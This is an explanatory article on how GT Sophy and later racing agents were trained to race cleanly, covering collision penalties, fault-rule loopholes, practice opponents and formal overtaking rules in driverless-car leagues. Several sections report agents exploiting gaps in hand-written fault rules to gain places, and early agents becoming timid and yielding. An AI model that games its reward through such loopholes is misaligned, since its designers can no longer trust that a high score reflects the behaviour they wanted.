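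Suppose the agent is on a long straight at Sarthe, 40 metres behind a rival. It completes a pass but bumps the back of the rival's car on the way, and the contact lasts for a single step. The table shows the points before weighting for a gentle bump and a hard one.

| Component | Speed difference of 2 m/s | Speed difference of 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Passing bonus | +60 | +60 |
| Any-collision penalty | −1 | −1 |
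| Rear-end penalty | −4 | −100 |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +54 | −42 |

Progress makes little difference here, since the agent earns roughly 5 points a step whether or not it passes. The paper does not give a unit for the velocities in the rear-end penalty. If they were in km/h, both rear-end penalties would be about 13 times larger, but the penalty for the hard bump would still be 25 times that for the gentle one.

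The totals assume that every weight is 1, which is unrealistic. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives default weights for a later Gran Turismo 7 agent: 1.0 for progress, 0.5 for overtaking and −0.5 for a squared-speed collision penalty. With these weights, the pass in the example adds 30 points, the gentle bump subtracts 2 and the hard bump subtracts 50. Leaving out the fixed penalties, bumping a rival to get past would increase the total reward up to a speed difference of about 7.7 metres per second, or 28 km/h. The 2021 agent may have had different weights, so these figures do not show what it would have gained.

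A squared penalty alone is therefore very lenient towards light contact, but Wurman and colleagues note that a small bump at the wrong moment can make a driver lose control. The any-collision penalty helps because it is the same for a tap as for a ram.

Often the agent could wait and pass cleanly instead of bumping the rival, and a small any-collision penalty can be enough to make it do so. GT Sophy's training discounts future rewards by about 1% per step, so a 60-point pass made two seconds later is worth about 49 points, 11 fewer than an immediate one. The rear-end penalty already takes 4 points from the gentle bump, so an any-collision penalty of a little over 7 points would make waiting the better choice. If the agent could pass only by bumping the rival, the any-collision penalty would have to exceed 56 points to cancel the whole gain, assuming that it and the rear-end penalty were the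 only ones.

So a small penalty can be enough, as long as the agent drives well enough to have a clean pass available.

### Agents that gave way

The earliest agents, which lost points for any collision, were sometimes too timid. Sony AI worried that human opponents would learn to exploit this, since a driver who knows that a rival will always yield can force it aside by moving towards it.

A large enough collision penalty can stop an agent from trying to pass at all. Suppose that one passing attempt in 20 ends in contact, and that a successful pass is worth 60 points. A penalty of about 1,200 points would then cancel the average gain from trying, and with any larger penalty, the agent does better by never attempting a pass.

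The same reasoning explains why the agent with a very large penalty pulled over and waited for everyone to go by. Under the 2021 passing formula, an agent loses about 60 points when it lets one rival past, so it loses about 420 when it lets all seven past, plus the progress lost while waiting. If the collision penalty is large enough, even a slight risk of contact with those seven cars lowers the expected reward by more than that.

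An overcautious agent may not be safer for the people racing it, either. The penalty for any collision gives the agent a reason to brake when another car gets close, and a car that brakes unexpectedly in front of a human driver is easy to hit. Sony AI doesn't report whether the early agents caused accidents this way.

The final reward function also penalised every contact, but it produced a competitive agent. Sony AI gives two reasons: GT Sophy had become better at driving near other cars, and it had trained against a better set of opponents. In the example above, if the chance of contact falls from one in 20 to one in 200, the same 1,200-point penalty reduces the reward by an average of only 6 points per attempt. Racing closely can then be worth the risk without any change to the reward function.

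Song and colleagues had trained their agent in an order that fits this explanation. It first learned to drive fast alone, then to overtake with a collision weight of 0.005. In one version, they doubled the weight to 0.01 for a third stage, and their agents could still pass all five computer-driven cars in the test. They trained in stages mainly because an agent that can barely drive will seldom experience an overtake, but this also meant that the agent had already learned to pass before the penalty increased.

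### Rules about fault

The engineers tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They wrote the rules for this by hand, using limited data and conversations with stewards who judge esports races.

Every version of the reward function left a loophole. Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

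A more accurate rule can produce worse driving, because an agent may learn to have different collisions from the ones people normally have. A rule might agree with the stewards on 95 of every 100 collisions in ordinary races, which might make it a useful assistant for a steward. But the other five may include a kind of contact that the rule excuses and a steward would punish. An agent that practises for thousands of hours will probably stumble on this contact, gain a place without losing points, and do it more often. After enough training, most of the agent's collisions could be of this kind, and the rule would judge them wrongly.

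Sony AI's account does not describe the individual loopholes, but a rule that always penalizes the car behind would create one. An agent could swerve in front of a rival, get hit, and receive no penalty.

Formula 1 drivers did something similar when they learned to release the brakes to be ahead at the apex. They had read the guidelines and knew which measurement to aim for. GT Sophy had no access to the text of any rule, but it could find the gaps by trying things and seeing which ones scored well.

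### One week to fix it

The agents that failed the private test before the July 2021 event were trained while these fault rules were in use. The team had only about a week to replace them. Training an agent to drive in traffic took 7 to 12 days on 21 PlayStations, so there was time for about one more round of training.

The team's main change was to adopt the three contact penalties, keeping the one for any collision small. Sony AI credits this penalty with closing the loopholes. The other two let the team punish clear offences more heavily without making the agent avoid every opponent.

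The new agents were much better behaved. In the July event, stewards gave them two collision infractions and one warning, and gave the humans one infraction. But the agents were still somewhat timid. In the *Peer Review File*, which *Nature* published with the paper, the team told reviewers that the agent once slowed down and moved over at Sarthe to let Tomoaki Yamanaka pass. Before the October rematch, the team worked on this timidity mainly by changing the situations the agent practised in.

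The start at Sarthe was especially difficult because the cars accelerate from a standstill and reach a chicane almost immediately. Eight copies of GT Sophy might get through fairly smoothly, but when humans were also racing, there was always a lot of bumping. The team tried many versions of the reward before it found a policy whose driving at the start was acceptable to the test drivers and didn't give up too many places. In the October race, GT Sophy used that policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one.

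Even so, the agent that started first collided with a human in the first chicane and dropped to last, though it recovered to win. Right after the official race, the same drivers ran a friendly rematch in which GT Sophy kept the starting policy throughout, and the results were similar. The rematch was only one race, but it suggests that GT Sophy had not needed the more competitive policy to win.

The reward could not prevent every bad decision either. The October agent still sometimes tried to pass in the final chicane at Sarthe and got a penalty, even though it could have passed more easily later in the race. The team had doubled the off-course penalty there and switched off the passing bonus to discourage this.

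Nobody knows whether a better set of weights existed. The team studied the reward signals more thoroughly than most other settings, but every experiment occupied 10 to 20 PlayStations for a week or more. The team told the reviewers "we can only say they were sufficiently good," referring to the settings as a whole. Peter Wurman, who led the project, said in 2026, according to Sony AI, that it had not been easy to find a version that was confident enough to hold its line and also respected its opponents.

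### Removing the penalties

The best evidence that the penalties mattered is an ablation. The researchers compared their baseline agent with agents trained without the any-collision penalty and agents trained with no collision penalties. Each result is the average of ten seven-lap races at Sarthe, with four cars running the agent against four running the October GT Sophy. The researchers recorded the team score and the number of questionable collisions, a rough automatic count of contacts that might have drawn a penalty.

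Wurman and colleagues plot the results without giving exact counts, but they report that the agent became "notably more aggressive" as they removed penalties. The scale for questionable collisions goes up to 120, compared with only 50 in the neighbouring chart for agents with different practice opponents. Test drivers and stewards also judged the agents with penalties removed to be much too unsportsmanlike, so the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the automatic count.

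The agents that lacked only the any-collision penalty still drove too aggressively, even though they lost points for hitting a car ahead and for the unsporting collisions on the team's list. This supports Sony AI's explanation that selective penalties leave loopholes and a penalty for every contact closes them.

The experiment did not include agents with only the any-collision penalty, so it cannot show how much the other two penalties added. The case for them rests on the team's experience that a larger any-collision penalty made agents timid. The experiment also left out agents trained with the abandoned fault rules, so there is no published comparison of how many collisions they and the final agents caused.

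### Losing points for other people's mistakes

The contact flag is a cruder signal than a judgement of fault, but an agent can't easily cheat it. The game detects whether two cars have touched, whatever the angle or timing, so the agent can avoid the penalty only by avoiding contact.

The drawback is that the agent also loses points when another driver is to blame. Suppose GT Sophy is on the outside of a corner at Sarthe, level with a human on the inside. The human releases the brakes, gets slightly ahead at the apex, and slides wide into the agent's car. Under the formulas as written, the agent gets all three penalties because there was contact, it happened in a curve without the human hitting the agent from behind, and the human's car was ahead.

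Stewards might well blame the human. Alex Albon considered holding his line in this position because he expected the other driver to be penalised. GT Sophy lacks that incentive because its training penalises it regardless of what the stewards would decide. A human who discovered this could pressure the agent and expect it to give way more often than the rules require.

Penalising the agent for being hit has some value because it teaches the agent to allow for other drivers' mistakes. Under the FIA's guidelines, stewards are also meant to consider whether anyone tried to avoid a collision, and a driver who avoids contact even when in the right usually finishes more races. If the penalty is small, the agent can learn this caution and still fight for a corner.

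The formulas are too lenient in other cases. An agent that brakes suddenly on a straight and gets hit from behind receives only the any-collision penalty, although stewards might consider the braking dangerous driving. The rear-end penalty doesn't apply because the other car was behind, and the unsporting-collision penalty doesn't apply because the agent neither rear-ended nor sideswiped anyone.

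### Offences without contact

None of the eight components directly penalises unfair blocking. A defender who changes direction twice on a straight breaks Formula 1's one-move rule, but GT Sophy would lose no points for this unless the cars touched. The passing bonus gives GT Sophy a reason to block, since the agent loses points whenever a rival gains ground. The contact penalties can discourage unfair blocking only by taking away points for the collisions it sometimes causes.

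Similarly, an agent that forces a rival off the track gains ground without a penalty if the rival gives way before the cars touch. If Lando Norris had backed off in Miami just before the cars banged wheels, a contact flag would not have recorded the incident.

One of Nature's anonymous referees made a related complaint in the *Peer Review File*. The referee wrote that the paper spent many paragraphs on how hard etiquette is to define, but that the team seemed to mean only that certain collisions were not allowed. The team replied that racing allows some collisions, that the criteria depend on context, and that this was one of the hardest parts of the project to quantify.

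The referee was right about the reward function, in which every penalty for mistreating a rival involves contact. The team's reply better describes how people judged the finished agent. Test drivers could object to an agent that blocked unfairly even if it had never touched them, and the team considered their reports when choosing which agent to race. Some of GT Sophy's good conduct therefore probably came from human selection and not from the reward.

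Later agents have kept the basic design. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) describes an agent that drives using camera images. The agent receives a fixed penalty for any contact with another car and a second penalty equal to the square of the speed difference. As defined in the paper, the second penalty does not depend on which car was ahead, so it does even less to identify who was at fault.

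GT Sophy, the baseline agent in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, was trained with both a constant collision penalty and a "complex penalty that tries to determine collision fault". If the second penalty is wrongly not applied, the agent still loses points through the first.

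## How do an agent's view of its rivals and its practice opponents shape its conduct?

Two agents with the same reward function can treat their rivals differently. A contact penalty gives an agent an incentive to avoid other cars, but the agent also needs information about where those cars are and what they are doing, and practice against drivers who behave like the ones it will race. Sony AI credits improvements in both areas with enabling GT Sophy to race closely despite a penalty for every contact.

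### Three ways to describe nearby cars

GT Sophy's neural network takes a fixed number of input values, but the number of cars around it keeps changing. The engineers tried three ways of representing those cars in the input.

The first imitated lidar, the laser rangefinder on many self-driving cars. The game cast up to two dozen imaginary rays from the agent's car, and each ray returned the distance to the first rival it hit, or a maximum value if it hit none. This worked with any number of rivals, but a car could go undetected between two rays or behind another car. Twenty-four rays spaced evenly around a full circle would be 15 degrees apart, leaving gaps of over 5 metres at a distance of 20 metres, longer than most cars.

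The rays also didn't measure speed, so a reading of 10 metres is the same whether the car ahead is accelerating away or braking hard. An agent that can't tell the difference has to either hang back all the time or sometimes run into the car in front.

The second method divided the area around the agent into a grid. When the centre of a rival's car fell inside a cell, the agent received that car's velocity, steering angle and relative position. This fixed the speed problem, but if two cars shared a cell, the agent received data only for the nearer one. Also, when a rival moved a few centimetres across the border between two cells, its data switched to a different set of inputs, and the agent's output could jump. More training data might have smoothed the jumps, but an agent learns only from situations it meets. Human drivers might place their cars where the practice opponents never had, and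 the agent might then react abruptly with another car right beside it.

The engineers settled on two lists, one of cars ahead and one of cars behind, with the nearest first. Each list has seven slots, enough for every rival in an eight-car race, and zeros fill the empty ones. The lists cover cars up to 60 metres ahead (75 at Sarthe) and 20 metres behind. They include every car within range, even if another car blocks it from view, and a rival changes slots only when the order of the cars changes.

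Sony AI illustrates the result with an interactive chart of a moment from the October 2021 race, when a rival was beside GT Sophy on a straight. The chart shows how much future reward the agent expects from each combination of steering and pedals. If a reader drags GT Sophy's car closer to the rival, the agent still prefers to drive straight on, but it expects much less reward from steering into the other car. A steward would want roughly the same from a driver, although this is a single example that Sony AI chose. Sony AI gives no collision counts for the three methods, so the case against the rays and the grid rests on its engineers' reasoning and experience.

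The lists also have limits. At 300 km/h a car covers 75 metres in nine tenths of a second, so that is all the notice GT Sophy would get of a car that had spun and stopped on a straight. GT Sophy also gets only a single point for each rival, with a position, velocity and acceleration, whereas a human can see the whole car and which way it is facing.

In other ways GT Sophy has a better view than human players. It locates cars behind it as precisely as those in front, while they have to check their mirrors or look around with the controller. Wurman and colleagues point out that GT Sophy never practised against opponents with blind spots, so it did not learn to exploit them. It probably never learned to allow for them either, such as when a human turns in towards the apex without noticing a car on the inside.

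### Racing with only a front camera

*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* describes a later agent with a much poorer view. It drives in Gran Turismo 7 using an image of the road ahead, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers blanked out the rear-view mirror and removed the on-screen map and speed display. The agent also gets data that a car could measure about itself, such as its speed, acceleration and steering angle, but it gets no list of rivals while racing.

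One image doesn't show how fast another car is moving, so the network includes a memory that carries information from frame to frame. With it, the agent can estimate a rival's speed and keep track of a car that is no longer in view. When the researchers removed the memory, the agent could not overtake anyone.

GT Sophy and its successors learn with two networks: an actor, which drives, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. Only the actor is needed in a race, so during training the researchers gave the agent's critic the exact positions, velocities and accelerations of up to seven cars ahead and seven behind. The critic could then estimate a low reward for a move that was about to cause contact with a car outside the picture. But the actor could learn to avoid that move only if something it had observed earlier indicated that the car was there. It may remember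 a car that it has just overtaken, but it has no earlier sighting to draw on when a car comes up from behind without ever having been in front.

The agent's fixed penalty for contact had a weight of 6, and its penalty for the squared difference in speed had a weight of 0.5. The passing bonus had a weight of 3, so a complete pass over 60 metres was worth 180 points. If the speeds are in metres per second and the contact lasts one step, the agent loses 8 points for a bump at a difference of 2 metres per second and 56 points for one at 10. The agent uses the same discount rate as GT Sophy, so it loses about 34 points by waiting two seconds for a clean pass. On these rough figures, the agent loses fewer points by waiting than by hitting a rival hard, but more than by nudging one gently.

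The researchers tested the agent on three tracks. It started last, behind 19 cars driven by the game's built-in AI, and had four laps to reach the front. They compared it with a version of GT Sophy, with an expert player, and with Mikail Hizal, a champion at Gran Turismo World Series events in 2019 and 2020. They measured the winning margin and the total time each driver spent touching other cars.

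On the narrow Tokyo Expressway, the vision agent had the largest winning margin, larger even than GT Sophy's. The researchers think it judged gaps better because it could see which way the other cars were pointing. At Spa it matched GT Sophy and beat both humans. At Sarthe it finished further ahead than Hizal had in most of his races, but it spent more time in contact with other cars than he did. Most of those collisions happened around the first corner, where the cars were still close together. GT Sophy spent less time in contact there than the vision agent, which the researchers attribute to GT Sophy's exact data on rivals.

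The comparison with Hizal, if anything, favors the agent, because the researchers saved many versions during training and considered only those with less contact time than Hizal's worst race. The chosen versions still had more contact overall when raced 500 times each.

Both computer agents trained and were tested only against the built-in AI. The researchers varied the engine power and weight of the practice opponents' cars by up to 25% either way, which changed their speed but not the program that drove them. The results are therefore evidence about perception, but little evidence of how the agents would treat people.

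### Why copies are not enough

Wurman and colleagues found that self-play does not prepare an agent for humans who brake slightly earlier than its copies would. Even a small difference matters because the agent can't brake any harder than the human. Suppose two cars approach a corner at the same speed, 10 metres apart, and each loses 20 metres per second of speed for every second of braking. The human in front brakes 0.3 seconds before the agent. When the agent starts braking, it is going 6 metres per second faster than the human, and it stays that much faster while both brake at the limit, so the gap closes about a second and a half later. Even with quick reactions, the agent has to leave some margin before the human brakes, and racing its own copies gives it no reason to do so.

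The team's practice opponents were a mix of the built-in AI and agents that the engineers had picked by hand from earlier experiments because they behaved reasonably well. But according to Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion*, GT Sophy had never raced opponents as good as the four it met in July 2021. The team improved the mix again before the October rematch.

### The opponent experiment

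The team trained three groups of five agents from scratch to find out how much the practice opponents mattered. The first group practised only against the built-in AI. The second practised against older agents that tended to cause accidents. The third, the baseline, practised against the same mixture of opponents as the October 2021 GT Sophy.

Each agent then raced the October GT Sophy at Sarthe, in the same four-against-four format used to test the collision penalties. A team score of 19.5 again meant a tie, and the researchers again counted questionable collisions.

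| Practice opponents | Team score | Questionable collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in AI only | Middling | Many |
| Aggressive agents | Uncompetitive | More than the baseline |
| Mixture (baseline) | Best of the three | Fewest |

The agents that had raced only the built-in AI had not seen enough variety to cope with other opponents. Wurman and colleagues describe them as too aggressive. A steward would penalise either aggression or incompetence, but the two are hard to separate here because an agent that expects every rival to drive like the built-in AI will drive into space that a different rival is about to occupy.

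The agents that had practised against rough drivers kept away from other cars, which Sony AI calls a kind of "learned helplessness". The penalty for any contact helps explain this. If rivals often ram the agent whatever it does, driving near them brings penalties that skill does little to reduce, so the best policy is to stay away. A moderate penalty then has much the same effect as the enormous one that made an earlier agent pull over and let everyone past.

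The experiment is good evidence that practice opponents affect conduct, because the comparison was designed to change nothing else. However, it somewhat favoured the baseline agents, because they raced against the October GT Sophy, which had trained with the same mixture of opponents. Agents from the other two groups might have compared better or worse against humans.

### Situations that rarely come up

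Even varied opponents may not give an agent enough practice at particular moves. Some situations arise only if the opponents happen to cooperate, which Wurman and colleagues call the exposure problem. To practise a slipstream pass, the agent must be close behind another car on a long straight, which may happen only a few times in a race or not at all. If the car in front always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by keeping left.

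This matters for conduct because a small contact penalty works best when the agent can find a clean way past a rival. If an agent has learned only one way past and it is blocked, the agent has to stay behind or force its way through.

The team addressed this with mixed-scenario training. A retired Gran Turismo competitor helped them identify the situations most likely to decide a race on each track, and the engineers created many slight variations of each. At Sarthe these included starts with eight cars, slipstream passes against one rival, and the final chicane in light traffic. In the slipstream passes, simple controllers held the rival on a chosen path, such as the left side of the straight. The agent also drove ordinary stretches of the track with zero, one, two, three or seven rivals nearby.

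Starts were probably the most useful of these for sportsmanship, because cars are closest together at the start and a full race has only one. If the agent lost control during a test at Sarthe, the system also saved the game state from shortly before the mistake and started new practice runs from there.

GT Sophy learns from a store of past experience. When it drew from the store at random, it also sometimes lost a skill between one round of training and the next, so the engineers split the store into separate tables for different scenarios and took a fixed share from each.

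In team races against a slightly weaker GT Sophy, the full system scored 19.73. It scored 19.41 without the controllers that held rivals to a path, 18.57 without any slipstream scenarios, and 16.73 when the engineers also removed those scenarios and merged the tables. These scores measure competitiveness, and the paper reports no collision counts for these comparisons, so the benefit to conduct is plausible but unmeasured.

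### Racing against the public

In February 2023 Sony added GT Sophy to Gran Turismo 7, where its opponents were no longer experts invited by the team. Sony AI has since released three more versions.

| Release | Date | Where players could race it |
|---|---|---|
| Race Together | February to March 2023 | Four combinations of car and track |
| GT Sophy 2.0 | November 2023 | 340 cars on nine tracks |
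| GT Sophy 2.1 | March 2025 | 19 tracks, with well over 500 cars and player-chosen tuning |
| GT Sophy 3.0 | December 2025 | A paid add-on with 50 new races |

The first release was cautious. Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* (2023) explains that one player raced four GT Sophy cars and always had a faster car, except in a separate one-against-one mode with equal cars. Polyphony Digital also wanted the agent to set a good example. In the 2021 races it had sometimes put two tyres on the grass, which was legal but hard to do in a real racing car, so the engineers changed its training to keep it within the lines more.

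Michael Spranger of Sony AI described this version as "competitive but polite" in Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer*. He said it would try to overtake but would not "divebomb" players, meaning lunge down the inside from too far back. Peter Wurman added, "But if you make a mess, it'll take advantage." GamerMatters' *How's It Like Racing Against "Superhuman" AI in Gran Turismo 7*, an outside player's account, describes clean racing as rewarding but criticizes GT Sophy because, at the expert level, it would go "elbows out" through any gap and punished mistakes too effectively for casual players.

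Ordinary players were hard opponents for GT Sophy in a different way from champions. Patrick MacAlpine, a Sony AI researcher, recalls in Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality* (2024) that these players often did things the agent had never encountered in training, which could make it veer off the road. The team recorded such moments and recreated them as practice scenarios.

Testers also found that GT Sophy sometimes spun and crashed when four or more cars were directly ahead. It had rarely practised behind that many and hadn't learned to drive in a crowd, so accurate information about the cars didn't help. Because a deadline was close, the engineers limited how many cars it had to consider, even though they had rejected the rays and the grid partly because those methods hid rivals.

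The fault problem also came back. Alisa Devlic, another researcher on the project, says that the more precisely the team tried to define a collision, the more aggressive the agent became. Its conduct improved when the team changed the number and starting positions of its practice opponents and adjusted the sportsmanship rewards for crowded situations. Because the team changed all of these, it is unclear how much each change helped.

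GT Sophy 2.0 was designed not to be superhuman. Kaushik Subramanian of Sony AI said in GTPlanet's *How Sophy 2.0 is Different, and What Comes Next* (2023) that the team set up practice races to resemble the ones players would choose, with faster cars sometimes at the front and sometimes at the back. Experts at Polyphony Digital drove against each version and reported any unacceptable behavior. The engineers then removed or changed the part of the reward most likely to have caused it. Subramanian said getting the level of aggressiveness right was still a challenge.

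The team also wanted this version to make occasional mistakes, such as turning in late and running off the track, so that it would seem more human. A player driving alongside may find such an intentional mistake no more sporting than an accidental one.

Before release, the team discarded versions that had too many collisions per test race and ran automated tests on more than 1,000 PlayStations at once. In one test, GT Sophy drove all 20 identical cars on the track. That can expose problems in heavy traffic, but Wurman had told Digital Trends that races between AI agents don't show whether an agent is ready for the variety of human driving, so human testers were still needed.

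Some members of the public ram other cars for fun. An agent that never practises against rough drivers will be unprepared for them, but the opponent experiment suggests that an agent that practises mostly against them will learn to avoid everybody. Recreating particular bad moments in training may be a reasonable compromise, since the agent can learn to recover from them while still spending most of its time with opponents it can safely race.

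Sony's claims about the later versions are general. Polyphony Digital's *'Gran Turismo Sophy 2.0' Now Available in Gran Turismo 7!* describes an agent designed "with sportsmanship in mind" for players of all levels. Sony AI (2025) said it had trained version 2.1 to show "greater levels of sportsmanship, finesse, and temperament". Polyphony Digital called version 3.0 its most authentic AI racing behaviour so far. None of these announcements gives a collision rate against ordinary players, before or after the changes.

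Version 3.0 appears to be the latest GT Sophy. Yamauchi (2026), in *Gran Turismo 7 Spec IV update launching in two parts*, announced new tracks, cars and a family mode for October and December 2026, but no new version of the agent. Devlic has said that it would be great if GT Sophy and human players could continuously learn from each other. In that case, the players would become its practice opponents, and Sony AI could no longer choose those opponents by hand.

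## Can racing rules be given to an agent in exact form?

GT Sophy learns from penalties and practice, and never receives explicit racing rules. Teams that race real driverless cars usually use software that plans a path many times a second, and engineers can make it check each candidate path against a rule before the car follows it. This works only if the rule is written in exact terms, such as a distance, a speed or a side of the track.

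### Leagues that assign the roles

The Indy Autonomous Challenge is an American league in which university teams write the software for identical full-size driverless cars. In its 2022 passing competition, on the Las Vegas oval, two cars ran at a time, and race control signalled each to act as attacker or defender. Assigning these roles in advance avoided most arguments about overtaking. The league's *Autonomous Challenge @ CES* sets out what each role required.

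The defender must keep to the inner half of the track and may not touch the centreline. In the passing zone, it must also stay within 5% of a target speed. The attacker is "primarily responsible" for keeping a safe distance. It must stay at least 2 metres to the side, and at least 30 metres behind when the two cars' paths would cross.

To complete a pass, the attacker must get ahead, open a gap of 30 metres and move across to the inner lane. The pass counts once the whole car is over the centreline. The cars then swap roles. If both succeed, race control raises the target speed, in steps such as 80, 100 and 115 mph, until at least one fails.

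The defender must stay in its half of the track, so nobody has to decide how far alongside the attacker was at the apex or whether the defender changed direction twice. There is still a little room for gamesmanship, because the defender's team wants the pass to fail and a defender with a target of 125 mph could drive at 131 mph without breaking the rule.

The race director also has considerable discretion. A breach of the safety distances "may" end the match and disqualify the car, particularly if the director judges it clearly unsafe. If a crash disables one car, the other advances unless the director finds that the surviving car was at fault. In the final, the director chooses the winner after a crash "according to the circumstances". The league therefore had exact rules for normal driving but, like ordinary racing, relied on an official's judgment after a breach or crash.

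### Looser rules and two collisions

A car that must hold a steady speed on half of the track can do little to defend its position. In the league's second season, defenders got more freedom to choose their line, which made passing harder, according to *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (2024).

The racing gradually became closer. In January 2024, a car from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) began passing a South Korean team's car into one corner, ran side by side with it through that corner, and finished the pass in the next. Paul Mitchell, the league's president, told Performance Racing Industry's *Special Report* that cars had previously tended to pass directly or back off. A year later, the league ran a 20-lap exhibition race with four cars. Indy Autonomous Challenge (2025) announced a winning margin of under three tenths of a second, and Autonomous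 Vehicle International reported several overtakes and no incidents.

The league still assigns roles in its passing competitions. It held its first on a road course on 3 September 2026, at Laguna Seca in California, after six on ovals. In the format announced by Indy Autonomous Challenge (2026), two cars alternate between attacking and defending in increasingly demanding rounds, but the announcement gives no safety distances for the new track. Unimore, an Italian university team, won. In Purdue Engineering's *Purdue AI Racing team sets track record at Laguna Seca*, an adviser to the runners-up described "very tight spacings and no accidents".

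The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League, which began in April 2024, does not assign roles in its main race. Up to six cars now compete at once, according to *Mission Performance* (2026). A green flag permits overtaking at unlimited speed, and a yellow flag, sent after an incident, limits every car to 80 km/h. Within these rules, each car's software has to work out which car has the right of way.

*Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes how the TUM team handled the overtaking rules when it won the first season. The leading car may follow its normal line until the car behind starts an overtaking attempt, defined by set thresholds for distance behind and distance to the side. After that, the leader need not open a gap, but it must leave enough space if the space was there when the attempt began. TUM's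 software ignored any rival inside an imaginary cone behind its own car, so it made room only for a rival that was both close and far enough to the side.

The rule could not prevent every collision. In a two-car event that season, TUM's software predicted that the car ahead would head for the apex, and planned to follow it through two corners. The other car braked earlier than expected and TUM's car hit it. The cause was a bad prediction, not a mistake about right of way. GT Sophy's engineers worried about the same error when their agent followed human drivers.

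The November 2025 final produced a harder case. Unimore had passed TUM and was leading when it caught a slower car. According to evo India, Unimore clipped the back of that car at the first corner and hit the barriers, which put both cars out, and TUM won again. A member of one of the teams involved told City AM that even a human driver could not have avoided the collision.

A steward would normally look first at the car behind. But the right-of-way rule that Hoffmann and colleagues describe concerns space at the side, not how slowly the car in front may drive. The Indy rules covered this with the 5% limit, which made their races less like racing.

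### Right of way as a formula

Prignoli, Borrelli and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing*, turned a simplified version of these leagues' rules into mathematics:

- **Earning the right of way:** The attacker earns it by coming within two car lengths of the defender, with the two cars offset sideways by at least half a car's width.
- **Yielding:** The defender must then leave one and a half car widths on that side, or whatever space was available at the time if it was less.
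- **Avoiding a collision:** Throughout the pass, this is the attacker's responsibility.

The second rule depends on the past as well as the present, so the program has to store where both cars were when the attacker came within two car lengths. It keeps that record until the attacker drops back out of range.

The stored record makes the formula stricter than the wording. As worded, the rule gives the attacker space once it is both close enough and far enough to the side, but the formula checks the sideways offset only at the moment the attacker comes within two car lengths. A common way to pass is to follow directly behind the defender, one car length back in the slipstream, and then pull out. This meets the rule as worded, but under the formula the attacker would have to drop back and close up again, already offset to the side, to earn space.

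The third rule deliberately requires only the attacker to avoid collisions. Prignoli and colleagues argue that if the defender also had to avoid them, an attacker could exploit the defender's reactions, for example by forcing it off the racing line. Sony AI had the same worry about early agents that always gave way.

All three rules assume that everyone knows which car is attacking, and McLaren's dispute with the stewards after Austin in 2024 was over which car that was. A league can remove the doubt by announcing the attacker. In the drone races of *Strategizing at Speed* (2026), an automatic referee identifies the current attacker from the drones' positions and velocities, without access to their plans, and tells all the competitors.

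### Defining an unfair block

In *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (March 2025), Huang, Hao and colleagues tried to define unfair defending exactly. They simulated races between one attacker and one defender and wrote two rules for the defender, both based on a simple test for blocking.

Let *d* be a car's distance along the track, *e* its sideways distance from the centreline and *W* the width of a car. Subscripts D and A stand for the defender and the attacker.

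- **Block:** The defender is ahead and the cars overlap sideways, so that d_D > d_A and |e_D − e_A| ≤ W.
- **One-motion rule:** The defender breaks it if there are four moments, in order, at which the attacker is unblocked, blocked, unblocked and blocked again.
- **Enough-space rule:** The defender breaks it if there are two moments, in order, that meet the following conditions. At the first, the attacker is unblocked, more than 1.5 metres per second faster than the defender, and within one car width of the edge of the track. At the second, the attacker is blocked.

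The one-motion rule is a version of Formula 1's one-move rule, without its exception for drifting back towards the racing line. The enough-space rule stops a defender from moving across to block a faster car that has committed to the edge of the track.

The simulated track is 5.8 metres wide and the cars are 1.8 metres wide, so the attacker counts as near the edge only if its centre is at least 1.1 metres from the centreline. But the planner aims each car at a lane 1 metre from the centreline, so if the rule is taken literally, a deviation of 10 centimetres can decide whether it applies. Oscar Piastri complained about margins of this sort in Formula 1.

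### Choosing lanes, then paths

A rule of this kind is hard for ordinary path-planning methods to handle because they improve a path through small adjustments. A slight change in steering usually doesn't affect whether the defender has broken the one-motion rule, but at some point it turns a legal defense into a violation. Whether the defender has broken the rule also depends on several seconds of driving. Huang and colleagues therefore split the problem into two levels.

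At the upper level, the cars take turns choosing one of two lanes, for three rounds, which gives 64 possible sequences of choices. The program explores them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in Go programs. It tries out sequences and tests more often those that have gone well.

At the lower level, the program works out how the cars would drive each sequence over the next six seconds. It holds the attacker's path fixed and finds the defender's best path, then holds that fixed and finds the attacker's best path, and repeats until neither path changes. The result is an equilibrium, meaning neither car could do better by changing its own path alone. The cars must stay at least 1.8 metres apart throughout.

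The program then scores the result for each car and passes the scores back to the tree search. Each car's score is 1.1 times its own progress along the track minus its rival's progress. A defender that has broken the rule loses a further 15 points. In these experiments, a car "knows" a rule if the program includes this penalty when it works out that car's strategy. The strategy of an attacker that knows the rule therefore assumes that the defender will avoid the penalty.

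### Both drivers have to know the rule

Huang and colleagues generated 50 random starting states for a straight and 50 for a corner. In their basic example on the straight, the attacker starts 2.5 metres behind the defender in the other lane, travelling at 12 metres per second while the defender travels at 10. They ran every starting state with the rule given to neither car, both cars, only the attacker, and only the defender.

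The table gives the attacker's average lead after six seconds, which is negative if it was still behind. The figure in brackets is the defender's violation rate, which is almost certainly the share of runs with a violation. The paper calls it a percentage of frames, but every value is a multiple of 1/50 and each run gets one verdict under the rules.

| Who knows the rule | One-motion, straight | One-motion, corner | Enough-space, straight | Enough-space, corner |
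|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.10 m (0.04) | −1.96 m (0.20) | −2.10 m (0.16) | −1.96 m (0.16) |
| Both | +4.27 m (0.00) | +2.50 m (0.00) | +1.46 m (0.00) | +0.86 m (0.00) |
| Only the attacker | −2.10 m (0.94) | −1.96 m (0.88) | −2.10 m (0.36) | −1.96 m (0.32) |
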